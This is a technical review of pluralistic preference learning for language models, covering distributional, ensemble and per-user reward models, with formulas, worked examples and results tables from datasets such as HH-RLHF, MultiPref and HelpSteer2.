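Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, and proposed *distributional preference learning* as a partial remedy. Their reward model outputs a distribution of values for each response, meant to show how the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. This variation differs from the model's uncertainty due to limited data, which would vanish with unlimited votes. A response that divides people would still have a wide distribution.

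In the *mean-and-variance* version, the last layer of the language model produces two numbers for each response, a mean $m$ and a spread $s$ (the standard deviation), and the values follow a normal distribution. If the values of A and B are independent, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(A) - m(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. The loss for a vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. This model can reproduce the three results above. If A and B have a mean of 0 and C a mean of −1, and the spreads are 3 for A and 0.5 for the others, then A and B tie, B beats C 92% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time.

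The *categorical* version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced values in the range from 0 to 1. The chance that A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's value is higher than B's, plus half the probability that the two are equal. Because the distribution does not have to be a bell curve, it can have one peak near the top for people who love a response and another near the bottom for people who hate it.

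Neither version needs multiple votes on the same comparison, because both losses accept single votes. The model learns a wide spread when similar responses win and lose in a pattern that fixed scores cannot explain.

### Measuring hidden context

To estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]},$$

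where the variance and the average run over all responses $a$. It is the share of the variation in value that the text of the responses accounts for. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average squared spread is 1, then $r^2$ is 0.8, and the model attributes the other 20% to hidden context.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a label records helpfulness or harmlessness.

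| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the mixed data the lowest $r^2$, though neither was told which criterion applied. But the two columns differ so much that a single value means little. The categorical model is trained with a small bonus for spreading probability across values, which probably lowers its $r^2$. The measure is more useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model than for claiming that hidden context causes 47% of the variation in one of them.

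The conflict in the mixed data was also partly artificial. Before the researchers relabelled half of it, harmful prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary requests with helpfulness labels, so the two criteria seldom applied to the same kind of prompt. The test therefore shows that the method detects a strong conflict between two criteria, but differences in taste between annotators may be harder to detect.

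### Ranking by the worst case

With a distribution of rewards for each response, a developer can rank responses by something other than the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the value that a response's reward falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this is $m - 2.33s$. A response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a 1% quantile of about −3.0. It therefore ranks below a response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which has a 1% quantile of about −1.2.

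One example prompt asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had the higher mean, presumably because it was more helpful, but also the larger spread, so the refusal scored higher at the low quantile. The table gives the results for 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer. All the models were trained on the mixed data.

| Reward model | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
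|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% (47 prompts) | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% (57) | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% (38) | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% (60) | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% (25) | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking rule, which needs the spread of the predicted distribution. When answers were ranked by the mean alone, both distributional models favoured the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The categorical model's drop from 47 prompts to 25 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other model's drop to 38 could be.

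### Adding ties and strength of preference

An annotator who calls two responses equally good gives different information from one who strongly prefers the first, yet the loss above has no place for either answer. Zhang and colleagues built a mean-and-variance model that uses both. It predicts the difference between the two values, $d$, and converts it into the five answers that MultiPref's annotators could give:

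- a tie if $d$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5
- a slight preference if it lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction
- a significant preference if it is larger.

Training then fits the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it, much like training on soft labels when there are two answers.

This distinguishes annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree with each other. If the means are equal and $d$ has a spread of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the spread is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, half of them on each side. Plain votes would split evenly in both cases.

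The model also allows for correlation. People who like one response tend to like a similar one, so the two values rise and fall together and $d$ varies less than it would if they were independent. Its variance is

$$s(A)^2 + s(B)^2 - 2\rho\, s(A)\, s(B),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate $\rho$ from the text. They set it to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant that they tuned, and used it only in training.

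To find contested comparisons, they looked for pairs with similar means and large spreads. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings. A response counts as divisive if the classifier predicts many ratings of both 1 and 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
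| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model predicted individual annotators' choices as accurately as Bradley–Terry and was much better at detecting disagreement. Its advantage over the original loss is less certain. The original loss gave an accuracy of 53.3%, barely better than guessing, but it matched standard training in the experiments of Siththaranjan and colleagues, so the poor result may come from the training settings rather than from the loss. On HelpSteer2, the two versions detected disagreement almost equally well.

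### How good is an AUROC of 0.615?

A score of 0.615 means that, given two random comparisons, one with significant preferences on both sides and one without, the model ranks the first as more contested about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A developer might use the detector to find contested comparisons, perhaps to collect more votes on them. In MultiPref, about 110 comparisons in 1,000 have significant preferences on both sides. Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of the other 890, or 89 comparisons. If the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means it correctly flags about 21 of the 110. So about four in five flagged comparisons are false alarms, and the detector misses about four in five of the contested ones. Picking comparisons at random would still do worse, as only about 11% of them would be contested.

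The estimate is rough because only about 55 of the 500 test comparisons would be contested at that rate. The true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.70.

The comparison with single-score models also slightly overstates the new method's advantage. It treated a small gap in those models' scores as a sign of disagreement, and Nemotron got only 0.400. Reversing a detector that is wrong 60% of the time makes it right 60% of the time, so flagging *large* gaps in Nemotron's scores would have given 0.600. This may be because responses that differ a lot are both easier for a model to score differently and more likely to divide people.

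Even a weak detector can be useful for the cases it ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues applied their HelpSteer2 classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight were ambiguous. A model had asked the user to clarify in six of these, and it lost in five. The researchers suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks, but they did not check with human annotators whether people really disagreed about them.

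### Shapes other than a bell curve

A normal distribution has only one peak, so if half of people love a response and half hate it, the distribution gives that response an average value with a wide spread, wrongly predicting many lukewarm opinions. Categorical models avoid this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops them further by assigning probabilities to an ordered scale of scores. It shows that moving some of the winner's probability up one step, from score $k$ to $k+1$, never lowers its predicted chance of winning. The gain is proportional to the probability that the loser has a score of exactly $k$. Training on a single vote therefore pushes the winner's whole distribution upwards, and part of it can stay low only if other votes, on this comparison or similar ones, went the other way.

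*Diffusion Reward Models* drops the fixed scale as well. Its reward model starts from a random number and removes the noise from it in steps, guided by the prompt and response, as image generators do with random pixels. Each run produces one possible reward, and many runs give a distribution of rewards that can have any shape. The researchers report that this distribution has more peaks when annotators disagree more.

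However, extra peaks can appear even without separate groups of people. When the training data contain only choices between two responses, the method assigns artificial target rewards of 0.5 to the winner and −0.5 to the loser. If similar responses win about as often as they lose, the model will learn two peaks, whether people have opposite tastes or each person chooses inconsistently.

### Why votes do not determine the spread

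In the mean-and-variance model, the probability of a vote depends on the gap in means divided by the combined spread. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves all predictions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Votes alone therefore cannot determine the absolute size of the spreads, which statisticians call *non-identifiability*. In the Bradley–Terry model, only adding a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance.

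Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the ranking by mean, the ranking by any quantile, or $r^2$. It does matter when a developer compares spreads from two separately trained models, or uses the scores in reinforcement learning, where a reward ten times larger makes the penalty for drifting from the original model ten times weaker relative to the reward.

A more serious ambiguity is that the vote share from a single comparison does not determine both the gap between the two responses' means and their combined spread. An even split fits equal means with any spreads, and it approximately fits different means with very wide spreads. A 3 to 1 vote fits a gap of 0.67 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 6.7 with a combined spread of 10. Even a perfect estimate of the combined spread does not show which response is divisive. Comparisons with a third response can resolve this, as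 in the example of A, B and C. If a dataset has only two responses for a prompt, the model has to rely on what it learned from other prompts.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the values of different responses can be correlated, even unlimited votes on every pair cannot determine the means, spreads and correlations of those values. Infinitely many combinations predict exactly the same votes, even after fixing the units.

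They also prove that asking people to choose the best of three responses solves the problem, provided that values follow a normal distribution. Suppose two responses to a grieving user are secular and nearly identical, and a third is religious. All three have the same average value, so people split evenly between any two. If people's opinions of the three were independent and equally spread out, each response would be the favourite of a third of them. But people who like one secular response also like the other, so the religious response wins half the votes and the secular ones get a quarter each. The correlation can therefore be detected from choices among three responses, but not from pairwise choices. Annotators for Community Alignment already choose among four responses, so that dataset should contain some of this information.

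### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Fang and colleagues keep ordinary comparisons and add a judgment about each response on its own: whether its value exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$, and whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. In practice these could be questions such as "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this excellent?". The researchers call the thresholds anchors. If a share $q_k$ of people put the response above $\tau_k$, then

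$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{m - \tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

That gives two equations for two unknowns. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the solution is

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people find a response at least acceptable and 16% find it excellent, $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so the response has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If 60% find another response at least acceptable and 40% find it excellent, its mean is also 0, but its spread is about 3.9. Fewer people put it in the middle category, so opinions of it must be more extreme.

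The cut-offs for ties and slight preferences in Zhang and colleagues' model have a similar effect. If all means and spreads became ten times larger, the model would predict fewer ties, so the annotators' actual ties fix the scale.

The training loss combines the soft-label loss on comparisons with a loss on the anchor labels, which sort responses into low, middle and high. Fang and colleagues gave the anchor loss a weight of 0.1. In a simulation with known means and spreads, the model trained with anchor labels recovered both, while the one trained on comparisons alone did not.

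### Where the anchor labels came from

For real data, Fang and colleagues had other AI models score every response instead of asking people the two questions. They then set the thresholds so that the bottom quarter counted as low and the top quarter as high. A Skywork reward model produced one set of scores. The language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each produced another by rating qualities such as accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10. The table shows accuracy for reward models with 8 billion parameters.

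| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer2: RewardBench | HelpSteer2: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

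Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by several points for MultiPref, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2. On PPE-P the gains were about one point or less.

The larger gains may have little to do with identifying the spread. The models that supplied the anchors score between 82% and 93% on RewardBench, compared with 72.6% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref. The labels from these stronger models therefore add a lot of information about which responses are better, and any reward model might improve by learning from them. The experiments did not include a Bradley–Terry model with access to the same labels, which would have tested this.

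The anchor labels also violate an assumption of the proof, which treats each label as one person's opinion, so that labels vary as much as people do. Skywork gives a response the same score every time, so any uncertainty the reward model learns from these labels reflects how hard Skywork's score is to predict, not how much people differ. Information about human disagreement still has to come from the soft labels, but Fang and colleagues had discarded every comparison with an even split, which removed some of the most contested ones.

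They did find that anchors made the learned means and spreads less correlated, which suggests that the two no longer carried the same information. But on real data they tested only how well the models predicted single winners, not whether a large spread meant that people disagreed.

In another test, the reward models each chose the best of up to 64 responses, and a separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, graded their choices. The models with anchors earned the highest grades, and did better still when they ranked responses by a lower quantile. In reinforcement learning, the models with anchors gave steady results, while the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon began to reward responses that UltraRM rated poorly. This is evidence that anchors make a reward model harder to exploit, but the grader was again a model that gives each response a single score.

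Human anchors would be a better test, and a researcher could get them from HelpSteer2 by taking the shares of ratings above 2 and above 3 as $q_1$ and $q_2$. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on these ratings, and it had the highest AUROC of all their models. Using the shares as anchors would again assume that people use the scale alike, and the shares would be rough because each response has only three to five raters.

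### MixDPO: a distribution without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model that a developer could change to give a spread of rewards. It scores a response by how much training has raised the response's log-probability. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly the predicted probability of a choice depends on $\Delta$.

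In MixDPO, Imai and colleagues replace the constant with a distribution $p(\beta)$ that the model learns during training, so that some judgments can be firm and others weak:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

If $\Delta$ is 40 and $\beta$ is fixed at 0.1, the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the chosen response. If $\beta$ is instead 0.02 for half of the judgments and 0.18 for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but the predicted share falls to 84%. The model can then account for a fair number of dissenting votes while keeping $\Delta$ large.

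The model cannot represent people who want opposite things. Since $\beta$ is always positive, everyone leans towards the response with the higher score, and the model still predicts an even split only when the two scores are equal. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people prefer a response, not disagreement about what makes one good. The distribution of $\beta$ is also the same for every prompt, so it cannot identify which comparisons are contested.

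They tested log-normal and gamma distributions. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before preference training.

| Dataset | Model | Fixed $\beta$ | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
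| Community Alignment | Llama 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as the fixed constant in every row and added only about 2% to training time. The gamma version had the largest gains on PRISM but did much worse on HH-RLHF. However, these figures are not very stable. For Pythia on PRISM, the paper's appendix reports 58.7% with the fixed constant and 64.0% with the gamma version at the same settings, a gain of about 5 points rather than 11. For Pythia on HH-RLHF, it reports 65.3% with the log-normal version, below the 69.6% with the fixed constant.

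Imai and colleagues also propose using the learned variance of $\beta$ to measure how much preferences vary within a dataset. This variance was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for HH-RLHF, which fits the wider range of people and topics in Community Alignment. But the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so the scale of $\beta$ is again arbitrary. A policy that doubles its score gaps can halve every $\beta$ and make the same predictions, which reduces the variance of $\beta$ to a quarter. During training on HH-RLHF, the mean of $\beta$ fell along with its variance, as it would if only the scale had changed. Dividing the standard deviation of $\beta$ by its mean would remove this effect and make comparisons between datasets fairer.

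## Several reward functions instead of one: ensembles, groups and individuals

A mean-and-variance model can show that a response divides people, but not whether the people who like it also like some other response. Training several reward functions can capture this, because each function scores every response and so describes one consistent set of tastes. Developers can fit the functions to vote shares alone, or use annotator identity to fit them to groups or individuals.

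### Matching vote shares with a few functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses only vote shares. Its *ensemble* is a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For any comparison, the ensemble's predicted vote share for response A is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every comparison, this prediction equals the share of people who prefer A.

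Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response. Half of people prefer the short one to the medium one, half prefer the short one to the long one, and 70% prefer the medium one to the long one. Three functions can reproduce these shares:

| Function | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Short, medium, long |
| 2 | 0.3 | Long, medium, short |
| 3 | 0.2 | Medium, long, short |

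Only function 1 scores the short response above the other two, so the short response gets 50% against each of them. Functions 1 and 3 score the medium response above the long one, so medium gets 70% against long. A single Bradley–Terry model cannot match all three shares, because the two even splits would require all three responses to have equal scores, which would predict 50% for medium against long.

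The calibration error is the average squared gap between predicted and actual vote shares. An error of 0.01 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

### How small an ensemble can be

If everyone had fixed, consistent preferences, an ensemble with one function per person would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be enormous, and nobody can observe all of a person's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that a much smaller ensemble can come close. Imagine drawing $k$ people at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. For any comparison, this amounts to an opinion poll of $k$ people. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the poll's expected squared error is

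$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

The error, averaged over all comparisons and all possible draws, is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one draw must have an average error that small. Keeping the average error to $\varepsilon$ or below takes at most $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions, rounded up, which is 5 functions for an error of 0.05 and 25 for 0.01.

The proof does not show how to find those functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt whose vote shares are known exactly, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. With ten responses, 46 functions are always enough, but an efficient way to find them could also be used to check whether any population of consistent people could have produced a given table of vote shares. Halpern and colleagues show that an efficient check would solve the classic hard problem of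 ordering a list of items while breaking as few "this before that" rules as possible. The result applies to exact matches in the worst case, so good approximations may still be easy to find.

A calibrated ensemble might contain an extreme reward function. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a random person on a random comparison. They prove that functions with unusually high disagreement can have only limited weight, and that a developer can remove them without losing too much calibration. Suppose the best possible function disagrees with people 5% of the time, and the ensemble's error is 0.0001. Under one version of the guarantee, functions that disagree more than 37% of the time have at most 20% of the weight, and removing them leaves an ensemble with an error of at most 0.044.

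This guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, even the best single function would disagree with annotators about 37% of the time. At that level of disagreement, the theorem either counts no function as an outlier or allows an error above 0.25, which is worse than predicting 50% for every comparison.

### Training the functions in stages

To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time:

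1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, using squared error as the loss.
2. For each comparison, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the actual one. The difference is the residual, $e$.
3. Train a new reward model on the residuals, with the loss $\big(e - \sigma(r(A) - r(B))\big)^2$.
4. Add the new model to the ensemble, choose the weights again to minimise the error, and return to step 2.

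If the dataset lists the two responses in random order, the loss in step 3 is lowest on average when the new model gives A a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + e$. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the first model favours A. The ensemble predicts 100%, so the residual is −0.4 and the second model is trained towards a probability of 10% for A. It learns to favour B, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two models then reproduce the 60/40 split exactly. If 90% of people prefer A, the residual is only −0.1 and the second model is trained towards 40%, which favours B much less strongly. The new model therefore learns mostly from the comparisons that the ensemble predicts worst.

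Halpern and colleagues trained eight models in this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. They compared the results with an ideal single reward function that always matches the majority preference. They report in a figure caption that ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this function on all four datasets, but in the main text they write only that this happened "in many cases". The gains levelled off at about six models.

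The ideal function picks the majority's choice on every test comparison, but it can only predict 0% or 100%, so its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ when the majority's share is $p$. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any function and its exact opposite uses no information about the responses and always predicts 50%. Its squared error is $(p - 0.5)^2$, which is lower than the ideal function's whenever $p$ is below 75%.

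| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per comparison | Average majority share | Error of the ideal function minus error of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the ideal function on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble learned where people disagree. The result on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project is more impressive. A fairer comparison would have been with a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels, which can also predict probabilities such as 60%, but the experiments did not include one. The measured errors also include noise from the small number of votes. With four votes from an evenly divided population, even a perfect ensemble would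 have an average error of 0.0625.

The models in each ensemble ranked responses differently. For a question about the most difficult sport, one model's highest-ranked answer included chess and another's included base jumping. However, training pushes each new model away from the earlier ones, so it would produce some variety even if the models didn't reflect real differences between people.

### Why the functions need not be groups

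The vote shares for the short, medium and long responses could also have come from this population:

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50% | Medium, long, short |
| 30% | Short, long, medium |
| 20% | Short, medium, long |

In this population too, half of people prefer the short response to the medium one, half prefer short to long, and 70% prefer medium to long. But nobody in it likes the long response best, whereas 30% of people would if the earlier three functions described real groups. Pairwise votes can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected, but asking people to pick the best of all three responses would.

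Halpern and colleagues aim for any calibrated ensemble rather than trying to recover the true one, so a developer should not assume that a function with a weight of 0.3 describes 30% of users. Adding more structure does not necessarily help. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that, for populations made up of several Bradley–Terry models, researchers did not fully understand when even exact vote shares determine the individual models.

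### What a link between votes adds

Now take two prompts, one about necklaces and one about tax, each with a short and a long answer. Here are two populations that produce the same vote shares:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people choose | Short on both prompts | Short on necklaces, long on tax |
| The other half choose | Long on both prompts | Long on necklaces, short on tax |
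| Vote share for the short answer | 50% on each prompt | 50% on each prompt |
| People who choose the same length twice | 100% | 0% |

The two datasets are identical if the votes are anonymous, but if each vote has an annotator number, a few people who answered both prompts are enough to tell the populations apart. The difference matters to users because a model that always gives short answers disappoints the same half of population 1 on both prompts, while everyone in population 2 gets one answer they like. A user's vote on one prompt predicts the same preference on the other prompt in population 1 and the opposite preference in population 2.

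Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, use a similar example to criticise models that learn a separate distribution of value for each response. Such models don't represent which people like which responses, whereas a set of complete reward functions can. Their method, POPL, starts with a pool of random reward functions and goes through the votes in random order. At each vote it keeps only the functions that agree with the vote, or all of them if none do, until one function remains. Repeating this with new orders, and adding small random changes to the selected functions, produces a varied set.

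But POPL does not use annotator labels, so populations 1 and 2 would give it the same data. It would probably settle on population 1, because a general taste for short answers is simpler to learn than one that changes with the subject. That may often be a good guess, but the votes provide no evidence for it.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a comparison with the same person shows how much of the disagreement about it is lasting. To measure that part, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different people disagree, $D_{\text{diff}}$, with how often one person gives two different answers, $D_{\text{same}}$:

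$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

$\tau$ is the variance between people's average answers, counting A as 1 and B as −1. If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer to a repeated question 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6. It would be 1 if two equally large groups always gave opposite answers, and 0 if everyone had identical tastes. Repeating a question cannot distinguish indifference from other causes of random choices, so an interface also needs a tie or "can't say" option.

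Estimating $\tau$ for a single comparison takes far more votes than preference datasets contain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous votes per comparison and up to 64 repeats. Their theory guarantees that about 3,800 repeats and 15,000 anonymous votes are enough to classify one comparison correctly as random choice, lasting disagreement or indifference with 95% confidence, if the true values are at least 0.2 away from the cut-offs. Such guarantees usually overstate the number of votes needed, but a developer with five votes per comparison would still have to pool many comparisons and measure lasting disagreement for the whole set. The method also assumes that a person's repeated votes are independent.

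### Four ways to model users

The simplest way to use annotator identity is to assume that the population consists of a few groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns one reward function per group by expectation–maximisation. Training starts with rough functions, assigns each annotator to the function that best predicts their votes, retrains each function on its own members' votes, and repeats these last two steps. If function 1 gives each of an annotator's votes a probability of 70% and function 2 gives each one 50%, ten votes are about 29 times as likely under function 1 as under function 2, but two votes are only about twice as likely. Annotators with few votes can therefore easily end up in the wrong group.

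Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the smaller a group is, and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's, the worse a single reward function serves it. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and did not mind the tone. Short, positive reviews would have suited both groups, but the model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length.

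*Variational preference learning* (VPL) describes each user by a vector, or list of numbers, instead of by a group. A neural network called the encoder estimates the vector from some of the user's comparisons, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model then takes the vector and a response as input. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to predict people's votes. The developer doesn't have to name the tastes that the numbers describe, and can handle a new user by passing a few of that person's votes through the encoder.

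Other methods build every user's reward function from shared parts. PAL places each user between a few shared prototypes, and LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) gives each user a weighted sum of shared functions:

$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, r_k(y).$$

Suppose one shared function measures brevity and another warmth. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 and 3. A user who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2 values A at 1.6 and B at 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this user prefers A 73% of the time. If the weights are swapped, the prediction falls to 12%. For a new user, only a few weights have to be learned from their votes, which takes much less data than learning a whole reward function. But the model cannot represent a taste that none of the shared functions measures.

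All these methods struggle when each person votes only a few times. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) borrow a solution from online shops, which recommend products that similar customers liked. They build a graph that connects each user to the responses that user chose or rejected. Over several rounds, they update each user's vector using the vectors of those responses, and each response's vector using the vectors of the users who judged it. Two people who never judged the same response can then influence each other's vectors through a third person who judged some of the same responses as each of them.

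CoPL feeds the finished user vectors into a reward model built on a language model. This model has one small set of adjustable parameters shared by all users and eight alternative sets, and the user's vector determines which of the eight it uses. For a new user, CoPL finds earlier users who chose the same responses and averages their vectors, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences fit the new user's votes.

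| Design | What goes in | What training produces | What a new user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups (MaxMin-RLHF) | Linked votes and a number of groups | One reward function per group | Enough votes to identify a group |
| User vectors (VPL) | Linked votes | An encoder and one reward model that takes a vector | A few votes for the encoder |
| Shared parts (PAL, LoRe) | Linked votes and a number of parts | The shared parts and each user's weights | Enough votes to fit the weights |
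| Similar users (CoPL) | Linked votes with overlap between users | Vectors for users and responses, and a reward model | A few votes on responses that others have judged |

### Learning from eight votes per user

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users. In one version, half the users always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and each user voted 8 times. In the other, users belonged to four groups with different priorities, and each voted 16 times. All votes came from a pool of 25,993 comparisons, so each comparison received about three votes in the first version and six in the second. The table shows how accurately reward models built on Gemma 2B predicted these users' choices between new responses.

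| Reward model | Two groups, 8 votes each | Four groups, 16 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| One function for everyone | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| VPL | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| PAL | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| One function per group, told the true groups | 64.5% | 61.5% |

CoPL did nearly as well for 100 new users, with 63.9% and 61.6%. VPL and PAL hardly improved on a single reward function, although VPL gained about 2 points in the four-group version with a larger model. When the two groups wanted different responses, VPL's accuracy was 50.3%, no better than guessing, because it had learned only what both groups liked. CoPL's overall result implies an accuracy of at least about 54% on those comparisons, but it still made many errors.

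Most of those errors probably come from failing to recognise which new response a given user would find more helpful or honest, rather than from misjudging the user. When the graph model predicted votes on responses already in the graph, its accuracy was 85% with two groups and 90% with four. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small for the harder task of judging new responses.

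They also report that eight votes are enough to infer a new user's preferences, but the simulation made this easy. Each simulated user belonged to one of two groups and never made a mistake, so a single vote on a comparison that divided the groups identified the user's group. About half of the comparisons divided the groups, so the chance that none of eight would do so is about 0.3%. Real people differ in more than one way and sometimes vote inconsistently.

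### What it takes to recover average benefit

Annotator identity can also help a developer who wants one model for everyone. Anonymous votes cannot show which response is better on average, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof of this to any continuous formula linking value to votes. They then ask how much information about annotators would be enough to identify the better response.

Pairs of votes from the same person allow an approximate correction. Suppose half of users value A and B equally, and the other half value A more by 2 units. The average gap is 1, and under the Bradley–Terry formula A gets 69.0% of the votes. Standard training assumes that everyone has the same gap, so it infers a gap of only 0.80. Shirali and colleagues change the predicted vote share to

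$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V,$$

where $d$ is the average gap, $V$ is its variance across people and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example $V$ is 1, and a gap of 1 now predicts 68.6%, so training would infer almost the right value.

A second model, trained on pairs of votes, predicts how likely one person is to make two given choices. $V$ is estimated by entering the same comparison twice into this model. This spares annotators from repeating a comparison, but the model has to extrapolate from the pairs it was trained on.

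The correction fails when a minority has intense preferences. In the Pell Grant example, with stakes of 1 unit for 80% of users and 10 units for the rest, the formula predicts that 116% of votes will favour leaving the information out, while the true figure is 58%.

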